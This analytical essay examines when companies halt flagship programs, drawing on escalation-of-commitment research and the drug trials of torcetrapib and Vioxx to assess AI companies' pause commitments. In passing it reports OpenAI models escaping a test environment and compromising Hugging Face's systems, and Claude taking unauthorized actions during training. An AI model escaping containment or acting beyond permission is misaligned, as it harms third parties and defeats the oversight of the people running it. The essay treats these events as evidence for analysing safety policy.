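# When companies halt flagship technology programs, and what this implies for AI pause commitments

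## What counts as halting a flagship program?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made pause commitments, which are public statements that they would stop training or releasing their models under certain conditions. One of the newest comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because safe AI seemed achievable, and added in brackets: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

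Those models are Anthropic's business. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic and its main rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings. A promise to stop is therefore a promise to give up, at least for a while, what the rest of the company depends on. A few companies have done that because their product was dangerous. Drug makers have dropped their most valuable medicines after bad trial results, and airliners and self-driving cars have stopped running after people died. Other companies had evidence of danger and carried on.

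The condition in Amodei's sentence is a belief, and outsiders already dispute it. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quoted the sentence in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make an AI far beyond human ability act as people intend. The historical cases bear on whether a company that came to share Lifland's view would act on it, but they cannot settle the dispute itself.

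### The terms

A flagship program is a product or project on which a company's strategy, revenue or valuation heavily depends, as Boeing's did on the 737 MAX airliner. A halt is any stop to development, testing, production or sale, whether temporary or final. A pause is a halt that the company intends to end, such as Boeing's when it stopped building the MAX in January 2020 but meant to restart the line. A cancellation is a halt after which the company gives up the program, as Merck did with its painkiller Vioxx, which it took off the market in 2004 and never brought back.

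The trigger is the event or measurement that should set off a halt. In OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025, the *Preparedness Framework*, one trigger is a model reaching a "High" level of dangerous capability, after which OpenAI does not release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or body to order a halt. Anyone standing beside an escalator has it through the red stop button, which *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats as the simplest kind of stop. An outside veto is stop authority held by someone the company does not control. The US Federal Aviation Administration used one in March 2019, when it grounded the 737 MAX by emergency order.

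"Pacing", the softer word that AI companies tend to use, means slowing the rate at which capabilities advance without stopping development, so pacing alone is not a halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that all the companies building frontier models (the most capable at the time) had settled on the word, and said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded the one quoted above, says explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

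The line between a slowdown and a pause is less clear in practice, because a company can slow down by stopping one activity for a time. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei called this a delay, while *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called it a pause. Under the definitions above, it was a pause of one activity while the company's other work continued, which the phrase "Anthropic paused" would not make clear.

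### What an AI company can stop

A frontier model comes into being in stages, and a company can stop at any of them.

Training begins with pre-training, the largest stage. The model starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Computers feed it vast amounts of data, mostly text, and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and is rewarded for success, which makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. Many of these tasks let the model run code and use software tools, so it can do damage before any customer uses it. The company also tests the model during training. In one such test in July 2026, as Perez recounts, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

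Staff then use the model internally, including for research on its successors. Finally, the company releases the model, often to selected partners before the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 policy statement, divides the same sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and sets different protections for each.

The events of 2026 include stops at nearly every stage of a model's development and use. Anthropic delayed pre-training by six weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller training went on. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), Anthropic also adopted an experimental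 rule for internal use, under which it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before applying it to research on making future models more capable. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released.

These stops differ in what they leave running. A company that withholds a release still has the model, which its staff can use and a thief can steal. If it delays pre-training, it can keep selling its current models. Even a stop within one stage can be partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed while some high-risk training environments stayed shut, pending manual review or better monitoring. A promise to "stop" that does not name the stage could mean any of these, and their costs to the company differ widely.

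### Safety and money

Companies regularly end projects for lack of money, which is little evidence of whether they would give up a profitable program because it was dangerous. But financial and safety motives often occur together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described a week in September when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff. At the same time, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity.

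Stated reasons do not always show why a program was halted. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems. One of its cases is Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University. Critics had objected that Alpaca spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. A company could also overstate its safety concerns, since it can gain from looking careful. Fortune described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to appear more attuned to safety ahead of their share offerings.

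Chappidi and Singh's figures also show that the apparent motive for abandoning a system depends heavily on where the cases come from. Among 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents, ethical concerns (a broad category that includes bias, privacy and unsafe use) played a part in 81 and a shortage of resources in 4. Among 17 cases collected through an anonymous survey of practitioners, ethical concerns played a part in 3 and a shortage of resources in 9. The survey is very small, and a database of incidents over-represents harmful systems, so neither gives a fair estimate of how often safety stops a project. Still, anyone who relies only on public controversies will greatly overestimate how often ethical concerns end projects.

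A halt counts as a safety halt here if evidence of danger prompted it and the company had to address that danger before continuing, whatever else the company stood to gain. Harm also costs companies money through lawsuits, regulatory penalties and lost customers, so a company may end a dangerous program for purely financial reasons. Excluding every halt in which money played a role would leave hardly any. OpenAI's training pause qualifies as a safety halt because the company had to secure its research systems before resuming. The Pro plan halt doesn't qualify, since OpenAI needed more computing capacity to continue.

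### Six questions for every case

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice and not just a device, and an escalator accident illustrates this. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. None of them pressed the marked stop button, although it could stop the escalator, the danger was in plain view, and everyone present had the authority to use it. He died ten days later.

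Perez therefore separates what can technically be interrupted from who may order it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. He also faults existing AI rules for neglecting when operation may resume. For companies with a great deal to lose, cost has to join the list. That gives six questions:

1. Who found the evidence? It may have been the company's own staff, an independent committee, a regulator or a victim. In the July 2026 incident it was the victim: by Perez's account, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down with no idea who was behind it. Only four days later did OpenAI work out that the intruders were its own models.

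2. Was the trigger fixed in advance? A threshold that predates the bad news is harder to argue away, provided that people can tell when they have crossed it. Anthropic (2026), introducing the third version of its safety policy, admitted that its pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Companies can also move a trigger. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had once agreed to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, and had softened that language in February.

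3. Who had stop authority? Advice is not authority. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Lower down, OpenAI's August statement gives its safety, security and research teams a more direct role: if an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule it a false alarm within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

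4. Could an outsider compel the halt? In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone, though it contested the order and argued that nobody had shown any harm.

5. What did the halt cost, and did the company have a substitute? Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The price falls if the company has something else to sell in the meantime.

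6. What ended the halt? It could be a repair, a new rule, a date on the calendar or simple impatience. Anthropic's two models came back in stages, ending on July 1, after the company had trained a filter to block the known method of getting around their safeguards. Chappidi and Singh found that many suspended systems return, sometimes in a different place: Uber suspended its self-driving cars after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed testing in Pittsburgh.

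### When a halt has worked

A halt has worked if it came before much further harm and held until the company had fixed the fault or dropped the program.

The word "further" is needed because most halts follow some first injury. We judge promptness from when evidence that could have justified stopping reached someone able to act on it, inside the company or outside. A company that stops the day after a newspaper exposes a danger has not acted promptly if its engineers had described the same danger two years earlier.

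A company's motives don't affect whether a halt passes the test. A halt can work even if a regulator forces it on an unwilling company, and a voluntary halt can fail if, for instance, sales resume with the fault still there. The test also doesn't penalise false alarms, though Perez rightly treats them as failures too (an escalator that stops without warning can throw people down). A company could stop, find nothing wrong and lose a great deal of money, and the halt would still pass. That loss has to be counted under the fifth question.

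Halts that come before any accident are harder to classify. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's delay, so we have no earlier harm to measure from. The half of the test that still applies is whether pre-training stays on hold until security and alignment reach the standard the company stopped to meet.

### The choice of cases

The historical cases come from medicine, aviation, self-driving cars and chemicals. In each, the program mattered greatly to its company, and evidence of danger reached people who could have acted on it. Investigation reports, trial papers or company statements also make it possible to work out who knew what and when. Requiring such records favours public disasters over quiet early cancellations, which leave few documents.

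We deliberately included companies that should have stopped and did not, so that we could compare them with the companies that halted. Finding that every company that halted had an independent safety committee would be of very little use if the companies that carried on had committees as well.

Organisations also usually seem to carry on, at least with AI systems that have already caused harm. Perez had two language models from different companies code reports of such harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. Most of those systems were not flagships, so the figure cannot be applied to a company's main product, where there is more to lose by stopping. In 5 of the 17 cases in Chappidi and Singh's survey, the practitioner thought the organisation should have abandoned the system, but the organisation went ahead.

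## Why do companies usually keep a troubled flagship program going?

One possible reason an organisation carries on against the judgement of its own staff is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. A closely related idea is the sunk cost, money or time already spent that can't be recovered. Sunk costs shouldn't affect what to do next, but people often cite them as a reason to continue. In 1981 the US senator Jeremiah Denton argued that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion in it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars".

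*Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) gives the example of the Long Island Lighting Company, which set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for an estimated $70 million. The company kept going through cost overruns and regulatory setbacks until it had spent more than $6 billion, and the plant never went into commercial operation.

We can't tell from a story like this why the company continued. Its managers may have been defending their original decision, or they may have made an honest mistake about the remaining costs. Psychologists have run experiments to try to separate these explanations.

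### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, published the best-known experiment in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He had 240 business students each play the financial vice-president of an invented company whose two divisions had slid from healthy profits to small losses over ten years.

About half the students chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, and briefly wrote down why. They could not split the money. The other students learned that somebody else had already chosen. In the scenario five years later, some students saw that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had declined further, and the rest saw the reverse. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

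*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) gives the results for the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves. Those whose division did badly gave it 64.8 percent of the new money, or about $13 million, while those whose division did well gave it 46.0 percent, or about $9 million. Students who had inherited somebody else's choice put much less into a failing division than those who were responsible for it. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people put in more money in the hope of proving that they were right the first time.

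Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students in Staw's experiment never learned what another million would earn in either division, so there was no correct answer. Putting more into a struggling division could be sensible if it needed the money and research takes years to pay off. Staw showed that responsibility changed how the students allocated money, but not that it made their allocations worse.

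### How well the finding has held up

The effect has been hard to reproduce. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest escalation, and their 96 participants reinvested an average of 46 percent, compared with 64.8 percent in Staw's study.

Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's case materials but changed the decision from research to advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, the average reinvestment was 54.1 percent after bad results and 55.2 percent after good ones. Students reinvested more after bad results in only two comparisons, both about advertising with quarterly figures, and neither difference was statistically significant. All the students had made the first choice themselves, so the tests can't show whether being responsible for that choice affected reinvestment.

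Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), did vary responsibility, in a Polish version of the original research decision with 365 participants. They found no sign that it made a difference. People gave more to whichever division was doing better. Unlike in the original, participants didn't have to justify their first choice in writing. This might matter, because someone who has written down their reasons arguably has more to defend. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and still found little escalation, so its absence probably isn't the whole explanation.

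Other replication attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and a 2022 study with a mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, reported "partial support" for Staw's work.

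The wider literature gives more support to the general idea. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies in the meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and found strong evidence linking money and time already spent to further escalation. Reviews of published studies can inherit problems such as journals' preference for positive results. Still, it seems reasonable to believe that past spending makes people more likely to continue, and to be much less sure that having personally made the first decision has that effect.

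Almost all the participants in these replications were also students or volunteers with nothing at stake, whereas real managers have careers to protect. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager whose future depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds, which can be rational for the manager but bad for the firm. We need evidence from companies to see whether this happens.

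### Firms with nothing else to develop

In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. The sponsors were all publicly traded companies. Some were mature firms with several products in development. Others were early-stage firms that had never brought a drug to market, and many of these had only one viable candidate.

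A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before the regulator decides whether to approve it. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a small number of people, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in a much larger group. The early-stage firms were more likely than the mature ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs had much less promising Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

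Small firms may have had worse drugs, which would explain their poor Phase II results but not why more of their drugs got that far. If both groups had applied the same standard after Phase I, the firms with worse drugs should have dropped more of them. The pattern was also stronger among early-stage firms with large cash reserves, so lack of money doesn't explain the persistence. If anything, cash seems to have let managers continue without first persuading new investors that the drug was worth it.

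Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers of single-product firms were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug candidate, even when doing so would have been better for shareholders. Dropping it may leave those managers with no firm to run, whereas a mature firm can move the people and money to its next drug.

The study is a limited guide to safety halts because drugs were not randomly assigned to firms, and the drugs were mostly disappointing, not necessarily dangerous. But the same managers would also lose their jobs if they cancelled a dangerous drug. A flagship program puts even a large company in a position similar to the small firm's, and AI companies that sell little besides access to their models are even closer to that position.

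### When other people bear the harm

A company can also continue a dangerous program without any bias at all, because continuing pays. Some invented numbers make this easier to see.

Suppose a company has spent $8 billion on a program. Finishing it would cost another $2 billion, with a 40 percent chance of a product worth $6 billion and a 60 percent chance of nothing. The expected gain from continuing is 0.4 × $6 billion − $2 billion = $0.4 billion, so on these figures the company should continue.

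That sum leaves out the $8 billion already spent, but including it doesn't change the result. If the company stops now, it has lost $8 billion. If it continues, it will have spent $10 billion in total, with a 40 percent chance of ending up $4 billion down and a 60 percent chance of ending up $10 billion down. The average loss is $7.6 billion, again $0.4 billion better than stopping.

With a 30 percent chance of success, continuing would lose $0.2 billion on average, so the company should stop. A manager who continued anyway to avoid writing off the $8 billion would be committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

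Now go back to the 40 percent chance and add a 10 percent chance that continuing causes $10 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $1 billion. Whether the company still gains depends on how much of that harm it has to pay for:

| What the company pays if the harm occurs | Expected gain from continuing |
|---|---|
| All $10 billion | 0.4 − 0.1 × 10 = −$0.6 billion |
| $1 billion | 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = +$0.3 billion |

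The program should stop if everyone's losses are counted. But a company that expects to pay only $1 billion makes money on average by continuing, as it would with any bill below $4 billion. The bill could well be that small, because victims may be unable to prove what injured them or may settle for less than they lost. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so a bankrupt firm would cover a smaller share of a larger disaster.

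People playing managers seem to discount harm to outsiders. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, had groups act out a company's decision about Panalba, a dangerous drug already on sale. None of the 57 groups given the ordinary version of the role would withdraw the drug, and 79 percent took active steps to keep it on the market. Of the people Armstrong asked about the decision in a questionnaire, 97 percent called it irresponsible.

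Escalation can hardly explain this, since the players had not developed the drug or spent anything on it. Armstrong attributed it to the role, arguing that people who thought of themselves as managers acted in the company's interest. Being ruthless is easier in a role-play, where there are no real patients. Even so, none of the 57 groups chose to stop, which suggests that ordinary people can decide to carry on without much difficulty.

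### The cost of stopping too early

Still, stopping is not generally the safe choice. In the first version of the example, with no harm to others, the company is right to continue even though it has a 60% chance of failing. Anyone who later studied only the failures would think the company had ignored the odds and wasted another $2 billion after spending $8 billion. Many supposed cases of escalation may likewise have been reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

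Early losses are also normal in research, and a company that cancelled every program after its first bad year would rarely finish a difficult one. Armstrong and colleagues cite the argument that managers can reasonably ignore poor results at first when they expect revenue to arrive long after the costs.

Outsiders can lose from a cancellation too. Suppose the product in the example is a medicine and, if it works, patients gain $5 billion worth of health beyond what the company can charge for. That adds 0.4 × 5 = $2 billion to the expected value of continuing, which turns the overall loss of $0.6 billion into a gain of $1.4 billion. Stopping would then be the mistake, and some patients might die because of it. The company would leave this benefit out of its accounts, just as it left out most of the harm.

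So the useful remedies help people tell bad programs from good ones, or give the decision to people better placed to make it. A rule that only makes stopping easier will end some good programs along with the bad. Statisticians who set stopping limits for drug trials have to make this trade-off explicitly.

### What helps people stop

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports experiments that are more relevant here than most because the participants were senior executives. They had to decide whether to drop a new product after a failing launch, and showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The researchers then tested five decision aids as remedies for this bias.

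Better information did not greatly reduce the bias toward continuing. This is discouraging, because seeking better information is the natural first response to a bad decision. Executives already inclined to continue can find reasons to do so in a detailed report as easily as in a vague one.

Asking the executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule they wrote themselves did not do much either, whereas committing them at launch to a predetermined rule written by someone else was among the most effective methods. It isn't clear why authorship matters so much, but perhaps people who write their own rule make it lenient, or feel entitled to revise it when the time comes. The difference is important for AI companies because they mostly write their own triggers.

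The other effective method was to bring in a new decision-maker when it was time to decide whether to stop or continue. This did slightly better than the predetermined rule. But none of the methods removed the bias completely.

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested a similar remedy in a working organisation, separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, and found only conditional support for it. Gunia and colleagues suggest that the remedy might fail if the new decision-maker identifies with the old one. Their historical example is Lyndon Johnson, who inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a fellow Democrat whose vice-president he had been, and raised it to 537,000.

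In the first experiment, 55 students read that an earlier participant had invested in a division of Staw's invented company, and that it had since done worse than the alternative. Students asked to imagine the earlier participant's thoughts and feelings put more new money into the failing division than students told to stay objective. In the second experiment, 54 students reviewed an employee whom someone else had hired and who had performed badly. Those who had first imagined the hiring manager's perspective gave the employee more pay and holiday.

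The third experiment used 33 economics students, who would be expected to know about sunk costs. Some wrote about a time they had worked with others, and the rest about a time they had worked alone. Those who wrote about working with others then invested more in a stranger's failing choice, and reported feeling worse about themselves after seeing how it had turned out.

These experiments were small, with 142 students in total, and two of the three main results were barely statistically significant. Given the trouble with Staw's original study, it would be unwise to rely on them heavily. Gunia and colleagues' practical advice is still plausible. They recommend true outsiders as decision-makers, since colleagues often share a department, a background or a loyalty. A deputy who helped build the program and then takes over from its founder is only formally a new decision-maker.

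Hiring a new chief executive with no attachment to the program does not solve the problem of harm borne by others, because that person still answers to the same shareholders and still sees an expected gain of $0.3 billion from continuing. A stopping rule based only on the company's own profits would also favor continuing. The decision would change only if the company expected to pay for more of the harm, or if someone who counts all of the harm had the authority to stop the program.

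## How do drug companies stop a leading drug?

Large drug trials give outsiders some of that authority. A data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees results while a trial is running, can recommend that the company stop. In December 2006, one committee reported that more patients were dying on torcetrapib, the heart drug Pfizer was counting on for its future, and Pfizer abandoned the drug within about a day. Committees also monitored trials of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, but Merck kept selling it for more than four years after one of those trials linked it to heart attacks.

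### What the committee does

In most large trials, a computer randomly assigns patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. This keeps people's hopes for the drug from biasing the results, but it also prevents anyone running the trial from seeing whether the drug is killing people.

Some harms, such as a rare skin reaction, can be linked to the drug after a single case. But some older patients will have heart attacks whatever they take. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the only way to detect a drug's effect on such events is to compare their rates in the trial's two groups. The agency strongly recommends a data monitoring committee when patients risk serious illness or death. US rules require one only for certain emergency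 research in which patients can't give consent.

The company usually appoints the members, sometimes together with the steering committee that manages the trial. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one should be a statistician. The company pays them, but they should have no other ongoing financial ties to it or its direct competitors. People known to have strong views about the drug are usually unsuitable.

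The company and the committee then agree on a charter that sets when the committee will meet, what data it will see and what it can recommend. Either side can write the first draft, but they should settle the charter before anyone looks at the results, and ideally before the first patient joins. The company therefore commits early to a procedure it did not write alone, and leaves the judgement to people who did not choose the drug. Both features resemble the remedies that worked best on the executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*.

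At each review, an independent statistician shows the committee the results for each group in a closed session that the company does not attend. The company can join an open session on matters such as how quickly patients are enrolling.

The FDA wants the comparison hidden from the company because knowing it could bias how the company runs the trial. A company that knew its drug was losing might change the definition of success or recruit a different kind of patient, and even an innocent change would look suspicious. An older reason is that people closely involved in a trial might not be objective about early signs of trouble. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health raised this concern in a 1967 report, which the FDA's 2006 guidance describes as the origin of formal committees.

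After most reviews, the committee recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It can also recommend lowering the dose, tightening the entry criteria, warning the patients, pausing enrolment, or ending the trial.

The committee can only advise, and the company decides whether to stop, but ignoring the committee's advice would be awkward. The ethics boards that oversee the hospitals can act on that advice themselves, and the FDA can ask for the committee's records once the trial is over. If the company carried on after being advised to stop, it would have to explain every later death to people who could read the advice.

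### How large a gap is too large

Researchers conventionally treat a difference as evidence of an effect if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. If a drug does nothing and researchers look at the data only once, at the end of the trial, the false alarm rate is 5 percent. But a committee looks many times during a trial, and each look adds to the risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks the rate rises to about 14 percent, and with twenty it reaches about 25 percent.

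Statisticians offset the added risk of false alarms from repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. One method applies the same stricter standard every time. With five looks, requiring a result that chance would produce only 1.6 percent of the time keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5 percent. A popular alternative, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, starts with a very strict standard and relaxes it later. With five looks, the gap between the groups has to reach 4.6 standard deviations (the usual unit for chance variation) at the first look, 2.6 at the third and 2.0 at the last. The stricter early standard makes sense because early results rest on few events and vary widely.

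Unlike in these examples, committees usually demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and the FDA says this is usually appropriate. If a committee wrongly concludes that a drug works and stops the trial, doctors may prescribe a useless medicine for years. Wrongly stopping for harm is also bad, because patients lose a drug that might have helped them, but waiting for stronger proof would mean that people in the trial keep taking a drug that may be killing them.

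When a drug seems to be achieving its main purpose, however, a committee may want a more precise estimate of a side effect before recommending a stop, because the benefit could outweigh the harm. The committee therefore needs to see data on both. It can also ask for unplanned analyses. Members still have to use judgement, although a stopping limit fixed in advance makes bad results harder to explain away.

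### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's best-selling medicine in 2006 was Lipitor, which lowers "bad" (LDL) cholesterol. The Sun Journal put its sales for the previous year at $12.2 billion and reported that it might lose patent protection by 2010. Pfizer was also losing $14 billion in annual sales between 2005 and 2007 as other patents expired. Torcetrapib, which was designed to raise "good" (HDL) cholesterol, was supposed to help make up for the lost sales. *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007) reports that Pfizer and outside analysts had once considered it the most promising drug the company had in development.

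The decisive trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, the active ingredient in Lipitor, and half took atorvastatin alone. The trial was supposed to last about four and a half years, and the Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006) gave its cost as $800 million.

Torcetrapib improved cholesterol levels as Pfizer had hoped. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported that after a year HDL had risen by 72.1 percent and LDL had fallen by 24.9 percent. The drug also raised blood pressure, as earlier studies had shown.

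The committee checked deaths monthly, and heart attacks, strokes and similar events quarterly, according to the FDA account in the cardiology magazine DAIC (2006). By the end of November 2006 it had counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it.

The groups were almost the same size, so if torcetrapib made no difference, each of the 133 deaths was equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The standard deviation of the gap between heads and tails in 133 tosses is √133, or about 11.5. The actual gap was 31 deaths, or about 2.7 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 0.7 percent of the time.

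The 0.7 percent makes the evidence seem stronger than it was, because the committee looked every month. A committee that looked at twenty evenly spaced points and stopped the trial whenever the gap reached 2.7 standard deviations would wrongly stop almost 5 percent of trials of a drug that had no effect on deaths. If it stopped only when the drug looked harmful, it would wrongly stop about half as many.

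Whether 2.7 is enough depends on the limit. A committee that required a probability below 0.1 percent at each look, a common standard for stopping early because a drug works, would have let the trial continue. A limit of 1 percent would have stopped it, but only just. If one of the 82 deaths had happened in the other group instead, the gap would have been 29 and the probability about 1.2 percent. With any fixed limit, a single patient can decide whether the trial stops, which is a good reason to let the committee consider other evidence. In this trial, heart attacks and other cardiovascular events were also more common in the group with more deaths.

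On Thursday, November 30, Pfizer held a meeting with analysts that PharmaTimes' *Pfizer faces share price collapse as torcetrapib is terminated* (2006) called upbeat. The committee's finding then reached Pfizer through the trial's steering committee, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). It arrived late on Friday according to Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, and early on Saturday according to the FDA. Executives decided within hours, according to a press account reposted by Global Action on Aging. That Saturday Pfizer began asking investigators to tell patients to stop taking the pills. It also announced that it was stopping every torcetrapib trial, not only ILLUMINATE, and it never brought the drug back.

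In the final analysis, patients on torcetrapib had a 58 percent higher risk of death and a 25 percent higher risk of a major cardiovascular event. The death figure includes the deaths that prompted the halt, so it does not independently confirm the harm, but the rise in cardiovascular events makes a chance result much less likely.

Nobody knew why the drug was harmful when Pfizer stopped the trial, and the results did not settle the question. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose blood pressure rose less, which counted against the obvious explanation that the drug did harm by raising blood pressure. If Pfizer had waited for an explanation, the trial could have run for years.

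No individual doctor could have spotted the problem either. There was about one extra death for every 240 patients on torcetrapib, over a median of 550 days. A clinic with 50 patients in the trial, half of them on the drug, would have had a tenth of an extra death on average. If the extra deaths had continued at the same rate until the planned end of the trial, about 60 more participants would have died.

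The halt worked by the test used here, but it's less clear how much willpower it required. A heart drug whose main trial showed extra deaths had almost no chance of approval, so running the trial for another month would have gained Pfizer little and exposed it to a large legal risk. Pfizer had lost the future sales as soon as the committee reported. It also had no torcetrapib customers or revenue to give up, and Lipitor was still selling.

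### How often trials stop for safety

Torcetrapib's end was unusual even in medicine, which has well-developed procedures for stopping. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a language model to sort the reasons researchers and companies gave for stopping 28,561 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. Safety or side effects accounted for 3.38 percent, and another 7.6 percent stopped because the treatment did not seem to work or the trial looked unlikely to show that it did. The most common reason, at 36.67 percent, was that too few patients had enrolled.

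Only 7.9 percent of trials stopped early. Multiplying that by the share of early stops attributed to safety suggests that safety ended about 0.27 percent of all trials, or one in 370. Safety stops were also relatively more common in Phase I, when a company has usually spent much less than it has by Phase III, the phase of the ILLUMINATE trial.

Estimates of how safety compares with business reasons vary a great deal:

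| Source | Trials | Stopped for safety | Stopped for business reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trial Completion Status and Reasons for Discontinuation* | 114 discontinued trials begun by companies | 14.9% | 17.5% ("administrative") |
| AdisInsight's *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024* | Stopped trials, January to July 2024 | 65 trials (includes failure to work) | 226 trials ("strategic") |

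The categories probably explain much of the disagreement, because a company that drops a drug whose side effects would make it hard to sell could honestly call the decision strategic. The official reasons may also be incomplete. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials reportedly stopped for lack of patients also had weaker genetic evidence that the drug should work, which is odd if enrolment were the only problem. They suggest that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug and gave a different reason.

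So safety may play a part in more than 3.38 percent of halts, though it would have to be several times more common to change the overall pattern. These figures also cover only trials, whereas a drug on the market brings in money every day the company keeps selling it.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx in the United States in May 1999. It relieved arthritis pain, and Merck hoped to show that it caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers. In the VIGOR trial, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen.

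According to a 2007 timeline from the US broadcaster NPR, VIGOR's monitoring committee learned in November 1999 that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The committee let the trial continue. In December the risk was still about twice as high on Vioxx as on naproxen. The committee again let the trial continue, but asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems.

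By March 2000, Merck had the results of a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen. Vioxx had roughly halved serious stomach problems, as the company had hoped, but 20 patients on Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November left out three of the 20. Merck said those three had come after a cut-off date for the analysis. The journal later published an expression of concern about the omission.

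Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx had not caused any. The argument had some basis, since naproxen does interfere with blood clotting, and the VIGOR trial had no placebo group that could have shown which drug was responsible. Vioxx had also looked no worse than a placebo in other trials, although those trials had recorded few heart attacks.

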